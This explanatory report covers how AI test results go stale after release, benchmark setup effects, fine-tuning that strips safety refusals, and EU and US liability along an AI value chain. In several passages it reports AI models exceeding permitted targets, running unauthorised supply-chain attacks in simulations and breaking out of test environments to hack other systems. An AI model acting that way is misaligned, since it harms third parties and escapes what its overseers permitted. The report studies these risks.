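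Inspections can be funded with little direct charge to small developers. The PCAOB gets most of its money from listed companies in proportion to their market value, and the smallest pay nothing. Elm would still pay indirectly through a higher audit fee, because an auditor who expects an inspection does more work and keeps more records. If a fifth of all audits were repeated at $500,000 each, the added cost would average about $100,000 per audit, or 0.5% of Elm's budget if it had to pay an equal share. California's working groups could write such repeat tests into their standards before the state requires audits.

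## How long a test result holds once a model is released

Repeating an auditor's test shows whether the auditor was honest only if the model hasn't changed. Alder may have changed its model by the time an inspector arrives, and a result that was accurate when the test was run may then be wrong for the model customers are using.

A test result covers one version of a model under one set of conditions. For example, the finding that Alder-1 broke into the practice network in 5% of attempts might come from 100 attempts of up to four hours each, using the version saved on 3 March with its safeguards off and a command line but no web browser. A reader who remembers only the 5% may apply it to a later version that has a browser and a whole day to work.

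Evidence that a model can do something lasts longer than evidence that it can't. If Alder-1 has broken into a network once, only a change to the model or its safeguards can outdate that finding. If it failed, a later attempt with better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt could succeed, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers often justify a release partly by what the model failed to do, so their case for release can weaken after the model is out.

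| Change after release | Conclusion it can undo | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Any of them | Nothing, until someone compares the versions |
| New tools or surrounding software | "It cannot do this task" | Successes already recorded |
| More computation at run time | "It fails within the limit" | Successes already recorded |
| A customer fine-tunes the model | "It refuses harmful requests" | Most dangerous abilities already found |
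| A new use | "It is accurate enough" | Results on weapons and hacking |
| A new jailbreak or prompting technique | "The safeguards hold" or "It cannot do this task" | Faults already found |

### Updates and new tests

Developers update their models often, sometimes under nearly the same name. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, lists three successive versions of Anthropic's Fable between June and November 2026 in its results table. In the same table, the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, rose from 72.9% to 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 after an October update that changed its name only by adding a date.

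An update can improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another, and a customer such as a hospital would want to know about both changes. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports mostly negative reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which often misjudges what the user wants. But he also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose GDPx benchmark gave Astra an alignment score four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

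Tests can improve after a model is released, even if the model stays the same. After the incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers had been using Sol since the summer. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors, which is a reason to treat its zero with caution.

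### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, and measures how efficiently it solves them compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model selects, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work out the game from scratch.

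OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games when the official software discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI published this about three weeks after ARC Prize listed the model with a low score.

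| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result in each | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Even the models' ranking depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra narrowly beats Claude Fable 5.2 when each runs with software adapted to it, but loses by 11 points in the standard setup.

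Readers easily miss differences in test setup. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapted setup and the second from the standard one. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

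The benefit of more computation at run time also depends on the software. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it stayed between 98% and 100% over the same range and, according to TNW, was 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. A tester therefore can't measure the two effects separately and add them up.

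OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its own products use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that fair comparisons need a standard setup without features specific to one provider. Its testing policy now allows results from both setups, labelled separately, because they "answer different evaluation questions". A safety tester mainly needs to know what a determined user could achieve, so the higher score is more relevant. If Alder's framework called for extra safeguards at 80%, the choice of software alone could determine whether the model got them.

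These games depend unusually heavily on remembering earlier moves, so thirty points should not be used as a general correction for weak setups. But outsiders with modest equipment can also build strong software around a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It ran on one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including some further training, so the surrounding software accounts for only part of it.

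### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals almost completely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments by Lermen and Rogers-Smith on several open-weight models. The original models refused all the unsafe instructions, while versions deliberately fine-tuned to comply refused about 1%. Other researchers used 340 training examples to remove the safeguards of GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own servers.

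Harmless training data can have a similar effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers took models that complied with none of the harmful requests on a standard test and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary examples. Even with the examples that did the least damage, the models then complied with more than 52% of the requests. Filters that screen training data do little to prevent this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that they can catch openly harmful examples but let harmless ones through.

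The company doing the fine-tuning may not notice that the model has become less safe. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image-generating models, found that harmful output often returned after fine-tuning while image quality and the match between image and prompt stayed the same or improved. If Birch Medical checks only whether its version of Alder-1 has improved at medicine, it could pass a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

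These experiments do not show that every customer's fine-tuning halves a model's safety. Alder may still run its own filters around Birch's version, which do not depend on the model's refusals. The researchers also measured refusals of harmful requests, and a hospital can learn little from those about whether a model gets drug doses right. But fine-tuning that weakens refusals might also weaken other trained habits, such as admitting uncertainty.

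Checking for a large failure takes few requests. If Birch's version now complies with 52% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses ten independent ones in a row is 0.48¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 1% to 3%, takes roughly 780 requests to each version, by the formula for comparing two rates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also found that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent, so Birch should repeat a test before trusting a good result.

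### Withdrawing a model

If Alder runs Alder-1 on its own servers, it can look for misuse, close accounts, block a new jailbreak and restore an earlier version. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days when an update made the model flatter users. But withdrawing a model forces downstream companies that rely on it to find a replacement, as happened in June 2026 when export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable out of public use.

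None of this works for an open-weight model. Alder can publish a corrected version, but people who want the old one can keep it, and they are the ones most likely to misuse it. Even limited sharing can be impossible to undo. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the parameters for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the copies.

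Open-weight models have one advantage for testers, because a downloaded copy changes only if its owner changes it. For years, Dunmore Hospital could run the exact version it had tested, and outsiders could repeat old tests on it. If the model runs on Alder's servers, Dunmore depends on Alder to keep the old version available and announce any change.

A developer planning an open-weight release should test what others could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even these versions fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. This kind of test is much more informative than testing whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it still covers only the techniques available at the time, and OpenAI cannot take the model back if someone develops better techniques.

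### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For Alder-1, the conditions might include the version, the tools, the computing limit per task and the filters. A customer who turned on web browsing would then know that the hacking result no longer applied.

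They also suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth, and review the system again after a new release or serious incident. Automated checks would run continuously to catch unannounced changes in a model's behaviour or configuration. Cedar Software, for example, could send the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because answers vary by chance, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Cedar needs someone to investigate each alarm, or its staff will soon ignore them all, including any that are real.

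Incident reports can reveal dangers that no tester thought of. The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by severity, such as two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must also update the reports, keep them for at least five years, and keep detailed records of their safety work for ten years. But a deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice Claude's false murder tip.

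The Code's rule on "similarly safe" models can also spare a developer some retesting. But developers must compare characteristics such as architecture as well as benchmark scores, and according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they typically have this information only about their own models. The rule is therefore more useful to Alder when it updates Alder-1 than to a small developer like Elm. However, if Alder accepted a rise of two points on a hacking test at each update, five updates could add ten points without a full test. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one, instead of the previous one, would prevent this.

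Testing everything after every change would be a mistake too. Suppose Alder updated its model every two weeks and repeated the full $250,000 round of tests each time, with a ten-day wait for results. It would pay $6.5 million a year, and the waits would total 260 days. Some of those updates would fix jailbreaks, and customers would be left with a known fault until the results came back. Developers should release urgent fixes first and test them immediately afterwards.

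A new test is worth its cost if:

**c · B > K**

Here c is the chance that the change has invalidated the earlier result, B is the loss Alder could avoid by finding out, and K is the cost of the test. If B is $2 million, a $250,000 round is worthwhile only when c is above 12.5%, while a $10,000 automated screen is worthwhile when c is above 0.5%. Alder could screen every update and run the full round only after a major update or a bad screening result. With two full rounds and 24 screens a year, its bill would fall from $6.5 million to $740,000. The main weakness of this method is that Alder has to estimate c before it has tested the change.

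Each retest also risks leaking the test's tasks, which would make the test less useful. ARC Prize has to send its tasks to the companies that run the models. The companies agree not to retain them, but ARC Prize's policy, ARC Prize Verified, acknowledges that some may leak over time. ARC Prize therefore replaces its benchmarks about once a year, and it doesn't test every model, partly to limit how often the tasks are exposed. Leaks are a bigger problem for a test that takes months to build, like Zero Energy.

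### What the hospital has to test itself

Alder's system card covers only the original model, not Birch's medical version or the program that Cedar built on it for Dunmore Hospital. Such cards concentrate on topics like those in the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has sections on biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement and resistance to jailbreaks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

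Some of this is useful to Dunmore. If the program can act on patient records, the hospital's security staff will want to know how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a document. But Alder's card doesn't show whether Birch's fine-tuning weakened that resistance, or whether Cedar's program sometimes drops the last page of a long record. Birch and Cedar have to supply those results. None of the three companies can tell Dunmore how the program handles the hospital's own abbreviations, drug list and patients.

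A study of an older kind of software shows why a hospital should check how well a model works on its own patients. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the program gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, while its developer had reported 76% to 83%. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. These results come from one hospital system and may not apply elsewhere, which is also why hospitals need to test locally.

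Dunmore can start with old cases, comparing the program's suggestions with doses that its pharmacists have checked. It can then run the program on current patients without showing doctors the suggestions. To rule out a serious error rate above 1 in 1,000, Dunmore needs about 3,000 suggestions in a row without a serious error, by the 3/n rule. That takes six days at 500 suggestions a day, but 300 days for newborns, who might account for perhaps ten a day. Alder might have replaced the model several times by then, so hospitals that use the same version need to pool their results for rare groups of patients.

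Only Dunmore can test how its staff use the program. A tired doctor on a night shift may accept a wrong dose that a pharmacist would catch during the day. The hospital could run a training exercise with invented patients, include some wrong suggestions, and count how many the doctors notice. A more accurate program may lower that count, because people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

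All these results apply to one version of the whole system, so Dunmore's contract should fix the version, require notice of any change by Alder, Birch or Cedar, and require the old version to keep running until the hospital has repeated its main tests. A six-day test with hidden suggestions would fit within 30 days' notice. The program also has to record which version produced each suggestion, because otherwise nobody can trace a wrong dose to the update that caused it.

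## Who answers for harm under the law

Suppose a patient at Dunmore Hospital gets a dangerous dose because the program gave bad advice, and the hospital's records show which version gave the advice. The records may explain the error, but who has to pay depends on regulatory duties, liability and contracts, which people often confuse with one another.

Regulatory duties are a company's obligations to the state, such as documenting a model or reporting an incident. If Alder neglects one, it may have to pay a fine, but the money goes to the government, not the patient. Liability is a company's obligation to compensate people it has injured, and courts usually decide it after the injury. Contracts determine which company ultimately bears the loss, and they bind only the companies that signed them, not the patient.

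Alder could therefore comply with every disclosure law and still owe the patient millions. The California and New York laws on frontier models, for example, impose duties that the state attorney general enforces, but don't give injured people a new right to sue.

### Regulatory duties along the EU value chain

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the value chain into developers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which correspond to Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dunmore. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that real value chains are often far more complex than the roles in the AI Act. One company can have two roles, and a role can pass from one company to another.

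Article 53 of the Act requires Alder to document its model for the companies that build on it, in enough detail for them to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum, including the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, instructions for integration and a description of the training data. The list does not include the results of safety tests. A separate annex covers the documents that regulators can demand, and it requires developers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluations and the results. The regulator can therefore find out how Alder-1 did in its tests, while Birch may have only the public system card.

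Birch then fine-tunes the model. Under the one-third rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), Birch would take on a model developer's duties only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of Alder-1's training compute. That much compute would cost roughly a hundred times as much as Birch's $500,000 project. Even above that threshold, according to the Commission, a modifier's duties are limited to documenting the modification.

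The compute threshold is much lower for a company that modifies an ordinary model and cannot estimate the compute used to train the original. Freshfields explains that the company must then use a threshold of one third of 10²³ FLOP. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $80 million, that much compute costs less than $30,000.

The guideline is a reasonable test of whether someone has in effect built a new model, but it doesn't reliably show who caused an injury. Birch could undo much of a model's safety training with a hundred training examples and still have none of a model developer's duties. The guideline is also only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

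The AI Act has different rules for finished systems. It defines the provider as the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which here is Cedar, the seller of the program. If a system is high-risk, its provider has most of the duties, including testing and risk management. Software that suggests drug doses is generally high-risk because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs approval from an independent body.

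Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes over the role of provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital that bought a general chat assistant and set it up to calculate doses would therefore take on a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

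The original provider loses that role but must help the new provider. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing, which is valuable to a downstream company that wants to run its own tests. However, the original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious developer can include that condition in all its contracts.

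Cedar must also have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, access and assistance it needs to comply. This requirement covers Birch and arguably Alder, because it applies to anyone who supplies a model used in a high-risk system. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A small company like Cedar may still have to accept whatever Alder's standard agreement offers.

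Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Cedar has to comply with the existing medical device rules. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that about three weeks after its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission sent its first requests for information, reportedly to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

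### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, determines when a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, a date the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change. It applies to products put on the market after that day. If Cedar sold its program in October, the patient must rely on the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software on its own was a product. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

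The new directive expressly covers software, including AI. The manufacturer must pay if a defective product causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

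A patient with no access to the model would struggle to prove a defect. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, possibly including its test records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

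The maker of a defective component is liable together with the maker of the whole product, so the patient could sue Cedar, Birch and Alder and collect the full amount from any of them found liable. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so Alder gets no protection from skipping a test that other experts knew how to run. This gives developers a stronger legal reason to test thoroughly than any of the documentation duties do.

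The directive does not compensate businesses for their losses. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

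If Alder-1 broke out of a pre-release test and damaged another company's servers, the Product Liability Directive would not help the victim, because the victim is a business and Alder has not yet put the model on the market. The victim would have to prove fault under the applicable national law. Jahangir discussed such gaps with Uuk and Brando Benifei, one of several members of the European Parliament who raised them after the testing incidents of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is sufficient for risks from autonomous agents. Even if she is right about prevention, a fine under the Act would not compensate the victim for the damaged servers.

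### Negligence and defective products in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on compensation for harm from AI, so injured people rely mainly on state law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that suits under existing laws will be one of the main routes to compensation in the near term, because Congress is moving slowly.

In a negligence case, the patient has to prove that the company owed her reasonable care, that it failed to provide it, and that this failure caused her injury. Courts often judge care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent, much like the earlier formula for whether a test is worth its cost. A jury would probably consider a company careless for skipping a $10,000 test that catches a common dosing error.

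Under ordinary negligence law, a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and anyone can foresee that a medical model will sometimes get a dose wrong. This weakens any defence by Alder that nobody could have predicted this particular answer. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also disputes the claim that AI's unpredictability defeats the legal requirements for causation.

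A product liability claim requires a defect in the product itself. Since a developer usually supplies the same model to many customers, most claims would concern a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many states, a claimant who challenges the design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. If Alder had tested a safer version and chosen not to release it, the test results would be strong evidence for the patient.

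It is less certain that a model counts as a product. American courts developed these rules for physical goods and have generally not applied them to services or to the ideas in a book. Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have tested whether the rules apply to chatbots.

### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app for conversations with fictional characters. Garcia's claims included negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

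In May 2025, the judge let most of the case continue, including a product liability claim, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let a claim proceed that Google had supplied the underlying model as a component and helped build it into the app. A developer like Alder would pay particular attention to that part of the ruling.

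The case ended without a decision on who was responsible. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the filings contained no admission of liability and the companies did not disclose the terms. Other courts can follow the 2025 ruling, but it was one trial judge's preliminary decision and does not bind them.

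JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who thinks strict liability for AI would discourage companies from deploying systems whose benefits greatly outweigh their harms. His argument is weaker against negligence claims, because a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still in progress. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They also allege that the company rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. If the case reaches a jury, the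 length and quality of pre-release testing could become evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in part that Adam broke its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to get around safeguards. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* with similar suits from San Francisco and Los Angeles. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge in the coordinated litigation, Ethan Schulman, took the early, organisational step of approving lawyers to lead the claimants' side against OpenAI and Microsoft.

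### Autonomous action and harm to third parties

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers all four companies in the medical example. The law does not decide who pays, because the companies can still argue that they did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more to blame. Courts might have rejected the autonomy defense anyway, but the patient no longer has to spend time and money arguing against it.

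The SAFE AI Act would go further at the federal level. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose Dunmore asks an Alder agent to find a supplier's prices, and the agent breaks into the supplier's server. The supplier has no contract with Alder and would probably have to prove negligence under current law. Under the draft, the unintended break-in could be enough to make Alder liable.

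A wrong dose fits this rule less well, because somebody asked the program for advice and a doctor acted on it. The sponsors seem to have had hacking in mind, since Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

Other members of Congress have similar plans. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

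The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, divides responsibility between developers and deployers in more detail. According to the National Law Review's summary, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but they could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This option would help Dunmore without leaving the patient to sue a bankrupt company. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which might lead to a constitutional challenge.

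### A wrong dose at Dunmore Hospital

Suppose a patient has a long medical record with her kidney results on the last page. Cedar's program drops that page. Alder's original model would have prompted for the missing results, but Birch's fine-tuning weakened that behavior, and the program suggests a normal dose of a drug her kidneys cannot clear. A tired doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient suffers permanent injury and $3 million in losses.

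| | Regulatory duty in the EU | Patient's claim in the EU | Patient's claim in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Document the model for companies that build on it | Maker of a component, if the original model was defective | Weak, unless the model was defective or Alder helped design the program |
| Birch | Agree in writing to give Cedar information and access, from August 2028 | Maker of a defective component | Careless fine-tuning or a defective component |
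| Cedar | Medical device rules now, AI Act duties from August 2028 | Manufacturer of the whole product | Defective design, inadequate warning or negligence |
| Dunmore | Follow the instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the program, from August 2028 | National malpractice law | Malpractice by the doctor, negligence by the hospital |

The EU column applies if Cedar, Birch and Alder put their products on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would start with Cedar, which made the program and lost the page. She wouldn't have to prove whether the missing page or the fine-tuning mattered more, since both contributed to her injury. Alder would defend itself by showing that its original model outputs a request for the kidney results. It would need a saved copy of the version that Birch fine-tuned, or old test records that cover the same situation.

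In the US, her lawyer would probably start with the hospital, because courts have long experience with malpractice. A doctor who prescribes such a drug without checking the patient's kidneys has probably fallen short of normal care, whatever the program suggested. Most states treat hospitals as providers of a service, so Dunmore would be unlikely to face strict product liability for Cedar's software. Cedar could argue that it had to warn only the doctor, not the patient, a rule that courts developed for prescription drugs. That argument would help against a claim of inadequate warning, but not much against a claim that the software is defectively designed because it loses pages.

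Alder's position would be much worse if its original model confused milligrams with micrograms and Alder had seen this in testing but had not told Birch. In the EU, the model would then probably count as a defective component. In the US, the test record would support a claim that Alder failed to warn its customers of a known danger.

### How contracts move the loss

Developers' standard business terms commonly offer a model "as is" and limit the developer's liability to the customer, often to the fees paid over the past year. They may also require the customer to indemnify the developer (cover its losses) if someone sues over the customer's product. If Birch pays Alder $200,000 a year under such terms, it may be able to recover no more than that, even if a fault in Alder-1 causes it to lose $2 million.

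Suppose a US court divides the patient's $3 million among the four companies as in the first column below. Birch has promised to cover Alder's losses, and Cedar has promised to cover Birch's, including whatever Birch owes Alder. In the last column, Cedar can pay only $1 million before it goes bankrupt, and state law lets the patient collect the rest from any of the others. She collects $600,000 from Dunmore and $1.4 million from Alder, which then recovers its money from Birch.

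| | Court's division | After indemnities | After indemnities, if Cedar goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0.3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Birch | $0.6 million | $0 | $1.4 million |
| Cedar | $1.5 million | $2.4 million | $1 million |
| Dunmore | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

Alder pays nothing in the end as long as either Cedar or Birch can pay. Birch expected to pay nothing, but it was protected only up to the amount Cedar could pay. Small companies often end up in Cedar's position because they cannot negotiate with a large developer and must accept a hospital's demands to win the sale. Many courts limit such clauses by refusing to make a company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly says so.

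Indemnities can also favour the smaller company. Several large developers promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. These promises generally do not cover bodily injury.

In the EU, a contract cannot reduce the patient's rights under the Product Liability Directive, but companies can divide the loss among themselves. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a software supplier with fewer than 50 employees. Birch might qualify as such a supplier, but Cedar would have to agree not to recover its losses.

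The contents list of U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on ["unconscionable liability limitations"]. A model product liability bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, would void contracts between businesses that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. It would still let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with each company's final share based on its contribution to the harm.

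A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes and exempt deployers, integrators and universities. The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for five years after release for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Neither bill is law, and the one on catastrophes would not help Dunmore's patient.

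### Whether passing a test should protect a developer

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one version, in which developers get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The reasoning is that a company may test less and write less down if it expects its records to appear in court. Immunity would let it be open about what it finds. It would also make costs more predictable, which matters most to a small developer that one lawsuit could bankrupt.

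Texas already offers limited protection of this kind. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself against the state attorney general if it discovered a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming. That defense does not apply to an injured person's claim under other laws.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would apply to the medical example. It would protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their product, as long as the developers publish documents on how the model works and what it cannot do. Developers would have to disclose their evaluations but would not have to pass an outside test. The patient might have to rely on a malpractice claim even if the main fault was in the model.

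In American medical device law, the depth of a government review can affect whether a manufacturer is liable for harm. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's most thorough form of approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer. In 1996, it had held that a quicker clearance, based on similarity to an older device, generally does not. According to the Court, the thorough review took the agency an average of 1,200 hours and the quicker one 20. Both decisions depended on the wording of a federal statute, so they do not set a rule for AI. Few AI tests are nearly as thorough as the longer review, which also allowed the agency to refuse approval.

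A safe harbour could mean that nobody pays for a serious injury. Suppose the main fault was in Alder-1 and a court would have assigned Alder 80% of the $3 million. In a state where each company pays only its own share, immunity for Alder would leave the patient $2.4 million short. Alder might have earned that immunity by passing tests on weapons and hacking, which provide no evidence about drug doses.

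A narrower rule would avoid the worst of this. It could protect only the version Alder tested, and only against claims about the risks the test covered. It could also create a presumption that Alder took reasonable care, which the patient could rebut by showing that Alder had hidden a bad result or later changed the model. The strength of the presumption could depend on the audit's assurance level. An audit that relied heavily on Alder's own information should not block a claim by someone who had no access to that information.

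Passing a test currently gives a developer no general protection from injury claims in the US or the EU. US courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not proof, that a product was safe enough. Breaking a relevant safety regulation carries much more weight and can be enough to establish a defect. Under the EU directive, courts similarly consider safety rules when deciding what people could expect, but presume a defect only when a company has broken one.

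### Test and audit reports as evidence

An audit report can help either side in court. If an auditor told Alder that its filters missed a third of dangerous requests in long documents, and Alder released the model unchanged, an injured person could use the report to show that Alder knew of the danger. If the auditor found no serious faults, Alder could use the report as evidence of reasonable care. The court would then have to check what the auditor examined.

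Cooley expects both uses and advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege before an audit. Privilege can keep communications with a lawyer out of court, so a company may have its lawyers commission the most candid tests. An auditor might then be unable to see the most candid results. The company would have trouble claiming privilege for a report that the law requires it to publish. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyer could still question the engineer who ran a test.

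Cooley reads the Illinois law as requiring developers to give the audit report to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, but DLA Piper found no explicit right for officials to see an unredacted copy. If Cooley is right, the attorney general could act on a finding that the public version leaves out.

US courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix faults. California does not apply this rule to strict liability claims. The rule also does not usually cover the investigation that led to the repair. Alder can therefore correct a dosing error without the correction being used to prove negligence, but the patient may still be able to use the test that revealed the error as evidence.

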